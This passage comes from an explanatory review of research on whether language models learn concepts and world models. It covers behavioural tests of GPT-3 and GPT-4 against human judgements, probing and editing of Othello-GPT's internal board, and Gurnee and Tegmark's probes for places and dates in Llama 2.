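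GPT-3's yes-or-no answers had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings. The theory predicts that structure should matter more than history, and action more than intention, for each of the three questions. But GPT-3's answers fitted only four of these six predictions, and tossing a coin would fit three on average. People also treated the question about the name differently from the other two, since an object can keep its name when someone uses it badly. The correlation between people's answers about names and results was 0.64, while for GPT-3 the correlation between any two questions was at least 0.93. GPT-3 therefore gave much the same pattern of answers whatever the question. Its answers matched people's less closely with each of five other ways of presenting the stories.

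GPT-4's answers correlated with people's at 0.88 for yes-or-no answers and 0.92 on a seven-point scale, and it distinguished names from results about as much as people did. Musker and Pavlick conclude that GPT-4 encodes the causal structure in the theory, but they found no evidence that GPT-3 does.

GPT-3 correctly answered thirteen of the fifteen plain questions Musker and Pavlick asked it about the three objects. For example, it answered that a mop made of unabsorbent material wouldn't work. But its answers about the stories did not depend on these causal facts in the way people's did.

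The test was also small and had at least one bad item. In one story, the whistle is a shell with its tip broken off, and its user whispers his dog's name into it instead of blowing. The expected answer was that the dog would not come. GPT-3's answer was that it probably would, which is reasonable, since dogs respond to their names. When Musker and Pavlick replaced the name with a random word, GPT-3's answer changed, but the original answer stayed in the results.

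Musker and Pavlick are cautious about GPT-4's success too. Psychologists generally assume that people pass this test because they have handled objects and pursued goals with them. If GPT-4 can pass without that experience, then passing doesn't prove that a subject has it, and researchers need to find out what GPT-4 does instead. GPT-4's success also can't be attributed to text alone, because OpenAI trained it on images as well.

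### Related words

If GPT-3 had learned only which words tend to appear next to each other, it should tie "mountain" more closely to "top" than to words with similar meanings. Digutsch and Kosinski (2023), in *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3*, examined this with data on priming, in which people recognise "lime" as a real word more quickly after reading "lemon" than after "dog". The data were reaction times from 768 students on 6,646 such word-recognition tasks. For GPT-3, they measured how close the two words' vectors were.

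In both cases, the link was strongest for a word's closest associates and weakest for unrelated words. But GPT-3's vectors depended much more on meaning. On average, pairs of opposites ranked at the 68th percentile of closeness and synonyms at the 62nd, while pairs that form common phrases, like "mountain" and "top", ranked at about the 30th. People's reaction times showed no such clear difference. Newer models also depended more on meaning than older ones.

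This seems to count against the view that GPT-3 tracks only co-occurrence, but the vectors came from text-embedding-ada-002, which OpenAI offered specifically for measuring similarity between texts. The emphasis on similar meanings may reflect that purpose rather than anything GPT-3 learned from predicting text. Digutsch and Kosinski chose vectors because GPT-3's predictions are very sensitive to irrelevant details. For example, replacing the space between "car" and "race" with a hyphen raised the log-probability of "race" from −10.27 to −6.52.

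### Does a concept stay the same from task to task?

A person who thinks turtles are like crocodiles will rate the two as similar, group them together, and list some of the same features for both. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-3 is consistent in the same way. The study measured the similarities among fifteen tools and fifteen reptiles and amphibians in three ways.

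In the first task, GPT-3 listed the features of each thing, such as "has claws". Suresh and colleagues collected 580 features and asked GPT-3 whether each applied to each of the thirty things, for a total of 17,400 questions such as "Are alligators ectothermic?" It answered yes to 7,845 of them. Two things counted as similar if they shared many features. In the second task, GPT-3 chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a target word. In the third, it rated the similarity of every pair from 1 to 7. Each task produced a map of the thirty things, with similar ones close together.

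People's maps were very similar to one another. The distances on one map accounted for 72 to 96 percent of the variation in the distances on another, even though the feature lists came from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium and the other answers from English speakers in the United States. The next table gives the percentage of the variation on people's maps that GPT-3's maps accounted for.

| GPT-3's task | People's features | People's choices | People's ratings |
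|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 89 | 78 | 89 |
| Choices | 82 | 80 | 69 |
| Ratings | 32 | 14 | 51 |

The map built from GPT-3's ratings also accounted for less than half of the variation in GPT-3's other two maps. Suresh and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's concepts may have no stable core. In a transformer, the vector for a word depends on the text around it, so a different task could produce a different organisation of concepts.

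A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that GPT-3 may not be able to use a numerical scale competently. Musker and Pavlick abandoned such a scale for GPT-3 because it didn't seem able to use one, and the map that disagrees with the others comes from the only task that used one. If that is the explanation, the ratings are weak evidence about GPT-3's concepts of turtles and crocodiles. The high figures in the table should also be read with caution. Half of the things were tools and half were animals, so any map that separates the two groups will account for much of the variation. Within each group, the map from GPT-3's choices looked very different from the human one.

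### From one odd-one-out trial to a similarity score

Larger studies have used the odd-one-out task, in which a person or a model sees three objects and picks the one that fits least. The task needs no numerical scale. The third object also gives a context for comparing the other two, so a turtle and a crocodile seem alike next to a hammer but less so next to a tortoise.

Suppose that the three objects are a turtle, a crocodile and a hammer, and that someone picks the hammer. That choice implies that the turtle and the crocodile are the most similar pair. To get from such choices to a score, researchers can give each object a list of numbers, and let s stand for the similarity between two objects' lists, calculated by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. They then assume that the probability of picking the hammer is

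e^s(turtle, crocodile) ÷ [e^s(turtle, crocodile) + e^s(turtle, hammer) + e^s(crocodile, hammer)].

If the three similarities are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.3 (invented numbers), the probability is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 1.65 + 1.35), or 0.71. The loss for this trial, calculated as for a language model, is −ln 0.71, or about 0.34. A computer adjusts all the objects' numbers to reduce the total loss over a large set of choices.

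The similarity score for turtle and crocodile is the probability that they stay together, averaged over every possible third object. If the probability is 0.71 with a hammer, 0.75 with a spoon and 0.10 with a tortoise, the average over those three is 0.52. Two objects with nothing special in common would score about 0.33.

Researchers have to fit the numbers because they could not ask people about every combination. THINGS, a widely used collection of 1,854 everyday objects, allows more than a billion trios. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses existing lists of 66 numbers per object, which other researchers had fitted to 4.1 million human choices.

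In 2025, Du and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences applied the odd-one-out method to recent models and reported the result in *Multimodal LLMs Can Develop Human-like Object Concept Representations*. Multimodal models learn from images or other data as well as text, so their success is little evidence of what GPT-3 could have learned from text.

### Concepts inferred from definitions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues used only base models, so their setup is closer to GPT-3's. Most of their results are for LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, at least fifty times as many as GPT-3.

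In a reverse dictionary task, a model reads a definition and supplies the word. Definitions usually avoid the ambiguity of single words such as "bat". The prompt contained one or more example definitions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, and then a new definition followed only by an arrow. LLaMA3-70B gave the exact word 79.5 percent of the time with one example and 89.5 percent of the time with 24.

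The model was doing more than matching text. In one version of the experiment, the prompt included the definition being tested, paired with a wrong answer such as a random letter. When this was the only example, the model copied the letter. As Xu, Zhang and colleagues added correct examples for other words, it increasingly gave the right word instead.

They then also took the model's activations at the final arrow, just before it produced the word, which gave a vector for each object. For every trio in the odd-one-out data, they calculated the similarity of each pair of vectors and counted the object outside the most similar pair as the model's choice. For example, if turtle and crocodile had a similarity of 0.6 and each had a similarity of 0.2 with hammer, the model's choice would be hammer.

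This procedure predicted individual people's choices 52.4 percent of the time. Guessing would get 33.3 percent, and because people disagree with one another, even the best possible predictor would get only about 67.7 percent. The model covered a little more than half the distance between guessing and that maximum, while FastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector, covered about 30 percent. LLaMA3-70B did worst where people seemed to rely on colour or texture, which is understandable because the people had seen pictures of the objects and the model had only read definitions.

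It was better at placing things on a scale within a category, such as ranking animals by speed or size. The correlation with people's ratings was above 0.5 on 48 of the 52 scales. The correlation was weakest for how old or young different clothes are.

The last comparison was with the brain activity of three people who had looked at 8,740 pictures of 720 objects in a scanner. For each small region of the brain, Xu, Zhang and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's vector to predict the region's activity, and tested it on objects they had left out. The predictions worked across many regions, particularly those that respond to categories such as faces, bodies and places. The lists of numbers based on people's odd-one-out choices added more in the early visual areas, which handle basic features of an image.

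A model trained only on text can therefore predict part of what happens in someone's brain when they look at a picture of a crocodile. The weighted sum is in effect a linear probe that predicts brain activity from the model's vectors. Its success shows that the model and the brain distinguish objects in partly similar ways, but not that the model uses these distinctions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models don't necessarily rely on these representations when they produce ordinary text.

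### Smelling a flower

If text alone can't teach everything about objects, the gaps should be largest for things people learn through their bodies. Xu, Peng and colleagues (*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, 2025) tested this on about 4,442 words, using two large collections of human ratings. One covers seven features that don't refer directly to the senses, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. The other covers how much people experience a thing through each of six senses, including smell and the sense of the body's internal state, and through movements of five body parts.

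Four models rated the same words, following the instructions that people had received. Xu, Peng and colleagues compared how closely a model's ratings matched those of individual people with how closely people's ratings matched each other. They counted the features on which they found no evidence that the model's ratings matched a person's less closely than other people's ratings did.

| Model | Trained on | Non-sensory features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movements (of 5) |
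|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models didn't reach the human standard for any of the senses or for movement. Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe their movements in writing, so a model may have little to learn from. The pattern fits LLaMA3-70B's errors on colour and texture. It also fits what psychologists know about people blind from birth, who learn about colours largely by inference and whose knowledge of them differs markedly from sighted people's.

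Training on images seemed to help. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features that people associate with vision, and the strength of that association accounted for 70 percent of the differences in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, it accounted for only 26 percent. The models in each pair also differ in other ways, and their developers have published few details, so this only suggests that training on images helped.

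It's also hard to say how much sensory information is absent from text. Ciaccio and Rinaldi point out in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (2025) that language may already carry a lot of sensory experience, in which case there is no sharp line between learning from words and learning from the senses. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study by Wu and colleagues, who trained models on some of the human sensory ratings and found a substantial improvement. One explanation is that the models had already learned much of the information from text, and the extra training taught them to express it as a rating. But the training could also have changed how the models organised the words.

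### Abstract words in 2026

Results still differ between tasks with newer models. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, repeated three psychological experiments with 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the first, the models listed associations for 293 abstract words, as people had done earlier. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

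Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the answers into four types: senses and movement, feelings and internal states, social matters, and associations with other words. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer answers about feelings and internal states. They also differed from people in which types of answer they gave for which words. The best model had an average correlation of about 0.38 with people, while two groups of people would have a correlation of about 0.97 with each other. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. A second experiment, with different words and types of answer, gave much the same result.

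In the third experiment, the models rated 751 words on fourteen scales, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion or to touch. The best model scored 0.76, compared with a human maximum of about 0.87, and larger models did better. On the 93 words used in both the listing and rating experiments, models reached 78 percent of the human maximum when rating but only 32 percent when listing.

Suresh and colleagues found almost the reverse, since GPT-3's ratings matched people worst in their study. The two studies used very different words, so the results don't conflict, but they do show that no single task reliably reveals a model's concepts. A model may have information about how "art" relates to feelings and still not use it when asked to list whatever comes to mind.

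Training after text prediction contributes to the gap between models and people. Chlapanis and colleagues found that base models, which are trained only to predict text, were moderately closer to people, although they also relied too much on word associations. However, the base models could do the task only when given worked examples, which could have influenced their answers.

### What a right answer can show

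An examiner testing people needs to ask only a few questions, because someone who can explain that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme can nearly always recognise one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that models have defined such a rhyme scheme correctly and then misapplied it in ways that no person who could define it would. Since 2025, researchers have called this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. GPT-3's answers about mops are an earlier, similar example. A correct definition is therefore weak evidence that a model has the concept, unless the model also applies it correctly in a range of cases.

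A wrong answer can be misleading too. GPT-3's trouble with rating scales could make its concepts look less stable than they were, and in the whistle story, a sensible answer counted as a mistake. Performance also depends on how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode messages in a simple code. It got 51 percent right when the solution was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one, although the rule was the same. Later models that reason before they answer do much better, but the effect persists.

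Agreement with people has another weakness as evidence, because text contains people's judgements. Both the ratings that Xu, Peng and colleagues used and those they used to check their results are public, so a model could have seen some of them in training. Direct copying can't fully explain the agreement, because the text-only models did badly on smell and movement, whose ratings are just as public as many of the others. But ordinary writing also records which things people find pleasant, frightening or alike, so a model could match people's judgements about crocodiles by learning what people write about crocodiles. The same problem affects the surveys of cultural values that researchers have given to models since 2023.

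Of these tests, Patel and Pavlick's rotated worlds address this problem best. Their examples used pairings that were unlikely to appear in GPT-3's training text, so it had to rely on relations among the words. But the test can't show whether GPT-3 used a map of colour space or many separate facts about which colours are close to each other. A later experiment with taxi routes in Manhattan showed that a model can answer well without a coherent internal map.

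## 2021–2023: the first internal evidence, from stories and a board game

In 2021, researchers began to look inside models for representations of the world, which a model's answers can't reveal. They used small invented worlds, such as a row of beakers or a game board, where they knew the true state of every object at every step and could compare it with the model's activations.

### Beakers and chests

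Someone who reads that a beaker was drained knows that it is empty without being told. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether language models keep track of such changes. They took BART and T5, two models already trained on ordinary text, and trained them further on two kinds of simple text. One listed the contents of several beakers and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other came from text adventure games, in which a player opens chests and picks up keys.

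To find out what the first beaker contained at the end, Li, Nye and Andreas averaged the model's vectors for the words that introduced it, such as "The first beaker has 2 green". In BART and T5, unlike in GPT-3, the vector for a word can also contain information from later words, so these vectors could reflect what happened to the beaker afterwards. A linear probe used this average to choose among statements such as "the first beaker has 1 red". The table compares the probe with some simpler methods by the percentage of objects for which each got every fact right.

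| Method | Beakers (%) | Text adventures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 95.2 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| Guessing each object's most common state | 32.4 | 81.8 |

Assuming that nothing changed is right 62.7 percent of the time for beakers, so that result is less impressive than it looks. The probe on T5 got every beaker right in only 14.3 percent of cases, and every fact about a text adventure right in 53.8 percent of cases.

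The causal test is more convincing. Li, Nye and Andreas wrote two texts that opened with the same list of beakers, but one ended by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. They ran the model on the first text, then replaced its vectors for the second beaker's description with those from the second text. Neither text empties both beakers, but if the vectors represent the beakers' contents, the combined vectors should represent both as empty. T5's next instruction made sense for two empty beakers 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 percent for the two original texts. BART's score also rose, from 20.4 and 16.1 percent to 57.7 percent.

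This shows that the models used the information to some extent. Li, Nye and Andreas present their study as a reply to Bender and Koller, but acknowledge that a coconut catapult involves a far richer world than a few beakers. In *Language Models as World Models*, a talk that looks back on the study, Andreas (2024) says that the model probably keeps the most recent text about each object and what that text implies. This is enough to determine that a drained beaker is empty, but it is much less than a simulation of the room.

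### A model trained on lists of moves

The pretraining data for BART and T5 probably included text about chests and keys. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, avoided this problem by training a model from scratch only on moves in the board game Othello.

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with four discs in the centre squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A single move can change discs several squares away, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

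The model, Othello-GPT, is a small transformer with eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. It has 60 tokens, one for each square except the central four. Its training data were 20 million lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4", with no explicit description of the rules, the board, or which squares are next to each other. The moves were legal but otherwise random, so there was no strategy to learn.

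On new games, the trained model's top choice was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained another model without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That model's error rate on games it had never seen was 0.02 percent.

They then trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to tell whether that square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47 percent of the time. Linear probes were wrong 20.4 percent of the time even in the best layer, not much below the 26.7 percent for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time in the best layer, compared with about 26 percent for an untrained network.

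These probes could not recover the board state from the activations of an untrained network, so Othello-GPT must have done much of the computation. But a probe with a hidden layer might have done the rest, so Li, Hopkins and colleagues also tested whether the model used the board state to predict moves.

For each test, they chose a square, such as E6, and a new state for it, such as black instead of white. They then used gradient descent, but adjusted the model's activations instead of its weights. If x is the activation vector and L is the probe's loss when the correct answer is the new board, each step is

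new x = x − α × (gradient of L with respect to x),

where α is the size of the step. They repeated this at every layer from the fourth to the last, because later layers could otherwise restore the original disc.

If the new board allowed N legal moves, they compared these with the model's N most probable moves, and counted both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included as errors. The average over 1,000 tests was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the model's predictions before the edit, scored on the same boards. Another 1,000 tests used boards that no list of legal moves could produce, so the model couldn't have been recalling what usually follows a similar list. In those tests, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

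*Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, the lead author's essay in The Gradient, compares the model to a crow that listens through a window as people call out Othello moves. The crow starts calling out legal moves of its own. Someone finds that it has laid out the board position in birdseed on the windowsill, and when they rearrange the seeds, the crow's next move fits the new arrangement.

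### "Mine" and "yours"

In March 2023, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda explained in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* why a linear probe could not find a board that the model evidently used. The model stored whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. Nanda had noticed a neuron that seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. Black usually makes the odd-numbered moves and white the even-numbered ones, so in both cases the disc on D1 belonged to the opponent and the disc on E2 to the player about to move.

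This suits the task because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players. If every disc on a board changed colour, black's legal moves would become white's, so a model that stores ownership can use the same rules for both players. The next table follows the square E3 through the start of a game.

| Move | Disc on E3 | Next to move | Owner of E3, for the next player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black plays E3 | Black | White | Yours |
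| White plays D3 | Black | Black | Mine |
| Black plays C4 | Black | White | Yours |
| White plays F3 | White | Black | Yours |

The disc stays black for the first three moves, but its label as the next player's or the opponent's changes each time. On the fourth move, white captures the disc, and the label stays the same.

To see why this makes a linear probe for colour fail, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the next player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is next and −1 if white is next. The disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe calculates a·m + c·t + b, with fixed a, b and c, and classifies the disc as black if the result is above zero. The results for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2b, as do the results for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Correct classification would require the first sum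 to be positive and the second to be zero or less, so the probe can't get all four cases right, even if m and t are stored perfectly. A probe with a hidden layer can compute colour from m and t, and Nanda suspects that the successful probes did this.

A linear probe could still recognise empty squares. If it always got those right and guessed the colour of the others, it would be right about 76 percent of the time. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) measured 75.0 percent accuracy for linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty. When they used "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, accuracy rose to 99.6 percent, slightly higher than for the probes with a hidden layer.

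The edit also became much simpler. In the example game, after white plays D3, black has five legal moves: C2, C3, C4, C5 and C6. The disc on E3 is "mine", since it is black and black is next. Adding the direction for "yours" at E3 to the activations should make the model treat the disc as white. Black could then also play E2, trapping E3 between E2 and E4. If the edit works, the model should give six moves a probability of about 0.17 each, instead of five moves about 0.20 each. Nanda and colleagues added such vectors at every layer in 1,000 test cases and got an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as with the original method.

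Othello-GPT explicitly represents "my disc on E3" but, as far as these experiments show, not "black disc on E3", which is how a spectator would describe it. The colour can be worked out from the disc's owner and whose turn it is. Baldwin (2024) found in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations* that a linear probe could also read whose turn it was more than 99 percent of the time. Before Nanda's result, someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white could have concluded that the model barely represented the board. A researcher who looks for "tree" or "fairness" in a language model could make the same mistake if the model uses different concepts.

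Williams warned that a definition chosen because it fits may match only by chance. But a chance match is unlikely to let researchers control the model's moves.

### Readable but not always used

Even in these models, an accurate probe didn't guarantee that the model used the board. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained Othello models of several sizes. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, chose legal moves about 95 percent of the time. A linear probe could read much of the board from the activations of one-layer models, but changing the encoded board didn't affect their predictions in the expected way, whereas models with four layers did use the board.

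This may be because a one-layer model has only the final step that turns activations into probabilities after that layer, and this step is too simple to apply the rules of Othello to a board. Similarly, in the eight-layer model, probes were about as accurate in the last two layers as anywhere, but edits there had little effect, presumably because the model had already used the board.

The small model shows that a model can predict fairly well without using an internal representation of the board. The result is also consistent with Branwen's argument, since the models that used one made fewer mistakes.

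The full-size model doesn't always seem to rely on its internal representation of the board either. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its board representation became fully correct. Late in the game, most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. But editing the board representation still changed the predictions in late positions, so the model seems to have used both methods.

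Baldwin also found that editing the disc on A1 sometimes changed the one on B2, because the directions for the two squares overlapped. Replacing the entire board at once worked surprisingly well in the middle layers, and the model still largely separated legal moves from illegal ones.

Baldwin then trained a new model on games in which each player preferred squares near one corner. A probe could identify the preferred corner up to 99 percent of the time. But a probe could do this 93 percent of the time even in a model trained on ordinary random games, since the positions of the discs reveal the corner. Baldwin changed the model's top-ranked move in some cases, but couldn't fully reverse its preference. Strong edits made it treat legal and illegal moves alike. A player's preference was harder to change than the ownership of a square because it was entangled with everything else on the board.

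### Many rules or one board

Some researchers who studied Othello-GPT's internals came to suspect that it used many local rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a neuron that follows one such rule. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the model towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". This is often right, because the disc on A4 may have trapped the discs beside it. When it hasn't, other parts of the model have to correct the mistake.

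A programmer would instead write one general rule for trapping discs and update the board after every move. A transformer can't easily do this, because working out the board after move 40 would require the board after move 39, which would require the board after move 38, and so on. The model has only eight layers, so it has to work out the board at every point in the game in parallel. Many rough rules that are usually right may be a practical way to do this.

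Singh and colleagues tried to describe each neuron with a short series of questions about the board and the last move. In the layer where they found most of these rules, this worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons that detected one particular line of discs that made a move legal. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 29 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent when a different line made the same move legal. The neurons therefore behave roughly as described, but in most cases something else also supported the move. Singh and colleagues note that some mechanisms are not local rules, such as those described in *Exploring How OthelloGPT Computes Its World Model* that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones.

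This evidence is compatible with the model having an internal board. Many of the rules take the board state as input, and Singh and colleagues could predict the neurons' activity about as well from the board that probes decoded from the model as from the true board. The rules describe how the model computes and uses its board. They make it less likely that the model has a compact theory of Othello that would work equally well on a larger board or with a new rule. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) similarly says that the network uses various brittle rules of thumb despite having a world model, so the world model explains only part of its behaviour. Since 2025, researchers have debated similar collections of rules in models that do arithmetic.

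The model could also be storing 64 unrelated facts instead of a board, and separate probes for each square can't rule this out. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats the square and its owner as distinct concepts and finds that the directions for different squares share a structure.

### Squares that don't matter yet

In Othello, a disc in a far corner often has no effect on which moves are legal next. A perfect predictor of the next move could ignore it for now, but Othello-GPT usually keeps track of it. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain this by dividing the training signal for a stored fact into three parts.

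Training to reduce errors on the next move leads the model to store facts that matter immediately, while training to reduce errors on later moves also leads it to store facts that attention heads can retrieve when needed. The model uses the same weights at every point in the game, so if it learns to track a corner because the corner matters on move 40, it will also track that corner on move 20.

Rofin and colleagues estimated how much different parts of the training signal contributed to Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. Errors in predicting the next move clearly helped the model learn the squares that affected that move, but had no clear effect on the other squares. Using the same weights throughout the game helped it learn both kinds of square. Probes were less accurate for squares that didn't yet affect the next move. This may explain why later tests of whether models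 track the board coherently found Othello models weakest at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves.

Training on the next token can therefore lead a model to represent more than it needs to predict that token, though the extra information may be less reliable.

### Other models and other rules

The original finding might have been specific to one small model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, each made an illegal move less than 0.1 percent of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8 and 6.2 percent. Training the models on ordinary text first often made them worse at Othello.

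Yuan and Søgaard then matched the activations of different models with a linear map and found that the models had learned very similar features. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes. But all the models were trained on the same lists of moves, so some of the similarity could come from patterns in the lists. The edits to the internal board are better evidence that it affects the predictions.

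*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained single models on games with two sets of rules, such as ordinary Othello and a version in which trapped discs disappear. The two games shared a representation of the board inside the model. Directions that a probe had learned from ordinary Othello could change the discs represented in the other game almost as well as directions learned from that game.

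In another experiment, they mixed ordinary Othello with a version that had the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. A single rotation of all the directions in a layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for a random set. The model had learned the same structure twice, independently of the names. This resembles Patel and Pavlick's rotated colours, except that here the structure is visible inside the model.

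### From Othello to ordinary text

Researchers still use Othello-GPT as a test case. *From States to Dynamics* (November 2026) applies probes and newer methods to Othello-GPT's activations to detect rule violations. But Othello differs from language in ways that make a model more likely to represent the board internally.

The Othello board contains everything about the earlier moves that affects which moves are legal next. No one can write down such a complete summary for text. The Gradient points out that researchers know at most a small part of the world model that a real language model would need. Even in Othello, where researchers knew exactly what to look for, they used the wrong labels at first.

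Othello-GPT also had plenty of room to represent the board. Nanda estimates that the board takes up about 128 of the 512 numbers in the residual stream. Using that much space is worthwhile for a model whose only task is to predict legal moves. GPT-3's residual stream is 24 times as wide, but GPT-3 has to predict text about everything people write about. A few simple shortcuts might be good enough for most subjects.

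Li, Hopkins and colleagues also trained a model on championship games, in which people chose their moves for strategic reasons. They had only about 140,000 such games and trained on four-fifths of them. The model made illegal moves 5.17 percent of the time, and the best probes got 9.4 percent of the squares wrong, compared with 1.7 percent for random games. The difference could come from the smaller amount of data, the strategy or both. Ordinary text is more like the championship games, since people write for reasons and many subjects come up only rarely, so the results for random games may not carry over to it.

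Experiments with Othello also can't show whether a model represents the world or only the text about it. The moves completely determine the board, so a model that mirrors one necessarily mirrors the other. For oaks and beeches, or Sydney and Canberra, the text can differ from the world.

Nanda considers Othello-GPT strong evidence that next-token prediction can produce a world model, but not evidence that it usually does so in language models. He guesses that large language models form world models when these reduce the loss enough to justify the space they take up, and that any world model would be one mechanism among many. It would then be easy to find cases where a language model contradicts its world model, because the wording of a prompt could trigger a different mechanism.

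## 2023 onwards: concepts found as directions inside full-size models

Ordinary text has no equivalent of the Othello board, but researchers could probe large language models for facts with definite answers they could look up, such as where Marseille is or when Cleopatra died. The Othello experiments had also shown that choosing concepts in advance was risky, and researchers developed ways to find a model's concepts without doing so.

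### Places and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama 2, Meta's family of open models, using the base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They ran names such as "Caspian Sea", "Fenway Park" and "Blanche of Castile" through each model and saved the residual stream at the last token of the name. A linear probe then used this to predict the place's latitude and longitude, or a date. The table shows the percentage of the variation in the true answers that the probes accounted for, on names they weren't trained on.

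| Names | Number of names | Linear probe, 7 billion weights (%) | Linear probe, 70 billion weights (%) | Probe with a hidden layer, 70 billion weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 88.1 | 91.1 | 92.6 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 79.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 21.9 | 35.9 | 31.2 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 78.5 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
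| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 78.8 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 56.4 | 74.6 | 73.9 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probes hardly improved them, so the information was already in a roughly linear form. The probes' accuracy rose through the first half of the model's layers and then levelled off, which suggests that the model retrieves information about a place as it processes the name. Asking for the location in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the probes noticeably less accurate.

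Larger models did better. Llama 2 also did much better than Pythia, a family of smaller open models. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama 2 learned from 2 trillion tokens and Pythia from 300 billion. GPT-3 is far larger than any Pythia model but learned from the same number of tokens, so its map may have been worse than Llama 2's.

A linear probe can predict latitude from a model's activations even if the model doesn't represent latitude. Suppose the model records only which country each place is in, with a separate direction for each country. The probe could give "in France" a weight of 46 and "in Norway" a weight of 62, and so put every French town at 46 degrees north. The resulting map would look roughly right, but the probe would have learned the latitudes from its own training data.

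Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether probes could locate places in a country left out of their training data. For each place, they measured the error as the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so guessing would score 50 percent. For the largest model, leaving out a country raised the average error from 7.1 to 16.4 percent. Leaving out boroughs of New York raised it from 26.2 to 43.3 percent, which is not much better than guessing. The error for dates barely changed, rising from 11.5 to 11.9 percent when they left out a century of historical figures.

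Probes trained without a particular country tended to put it in the right direction from the others but in the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own representation of geography, but accept that it might instead represent a hierarchy of regions that don't follow national borders.

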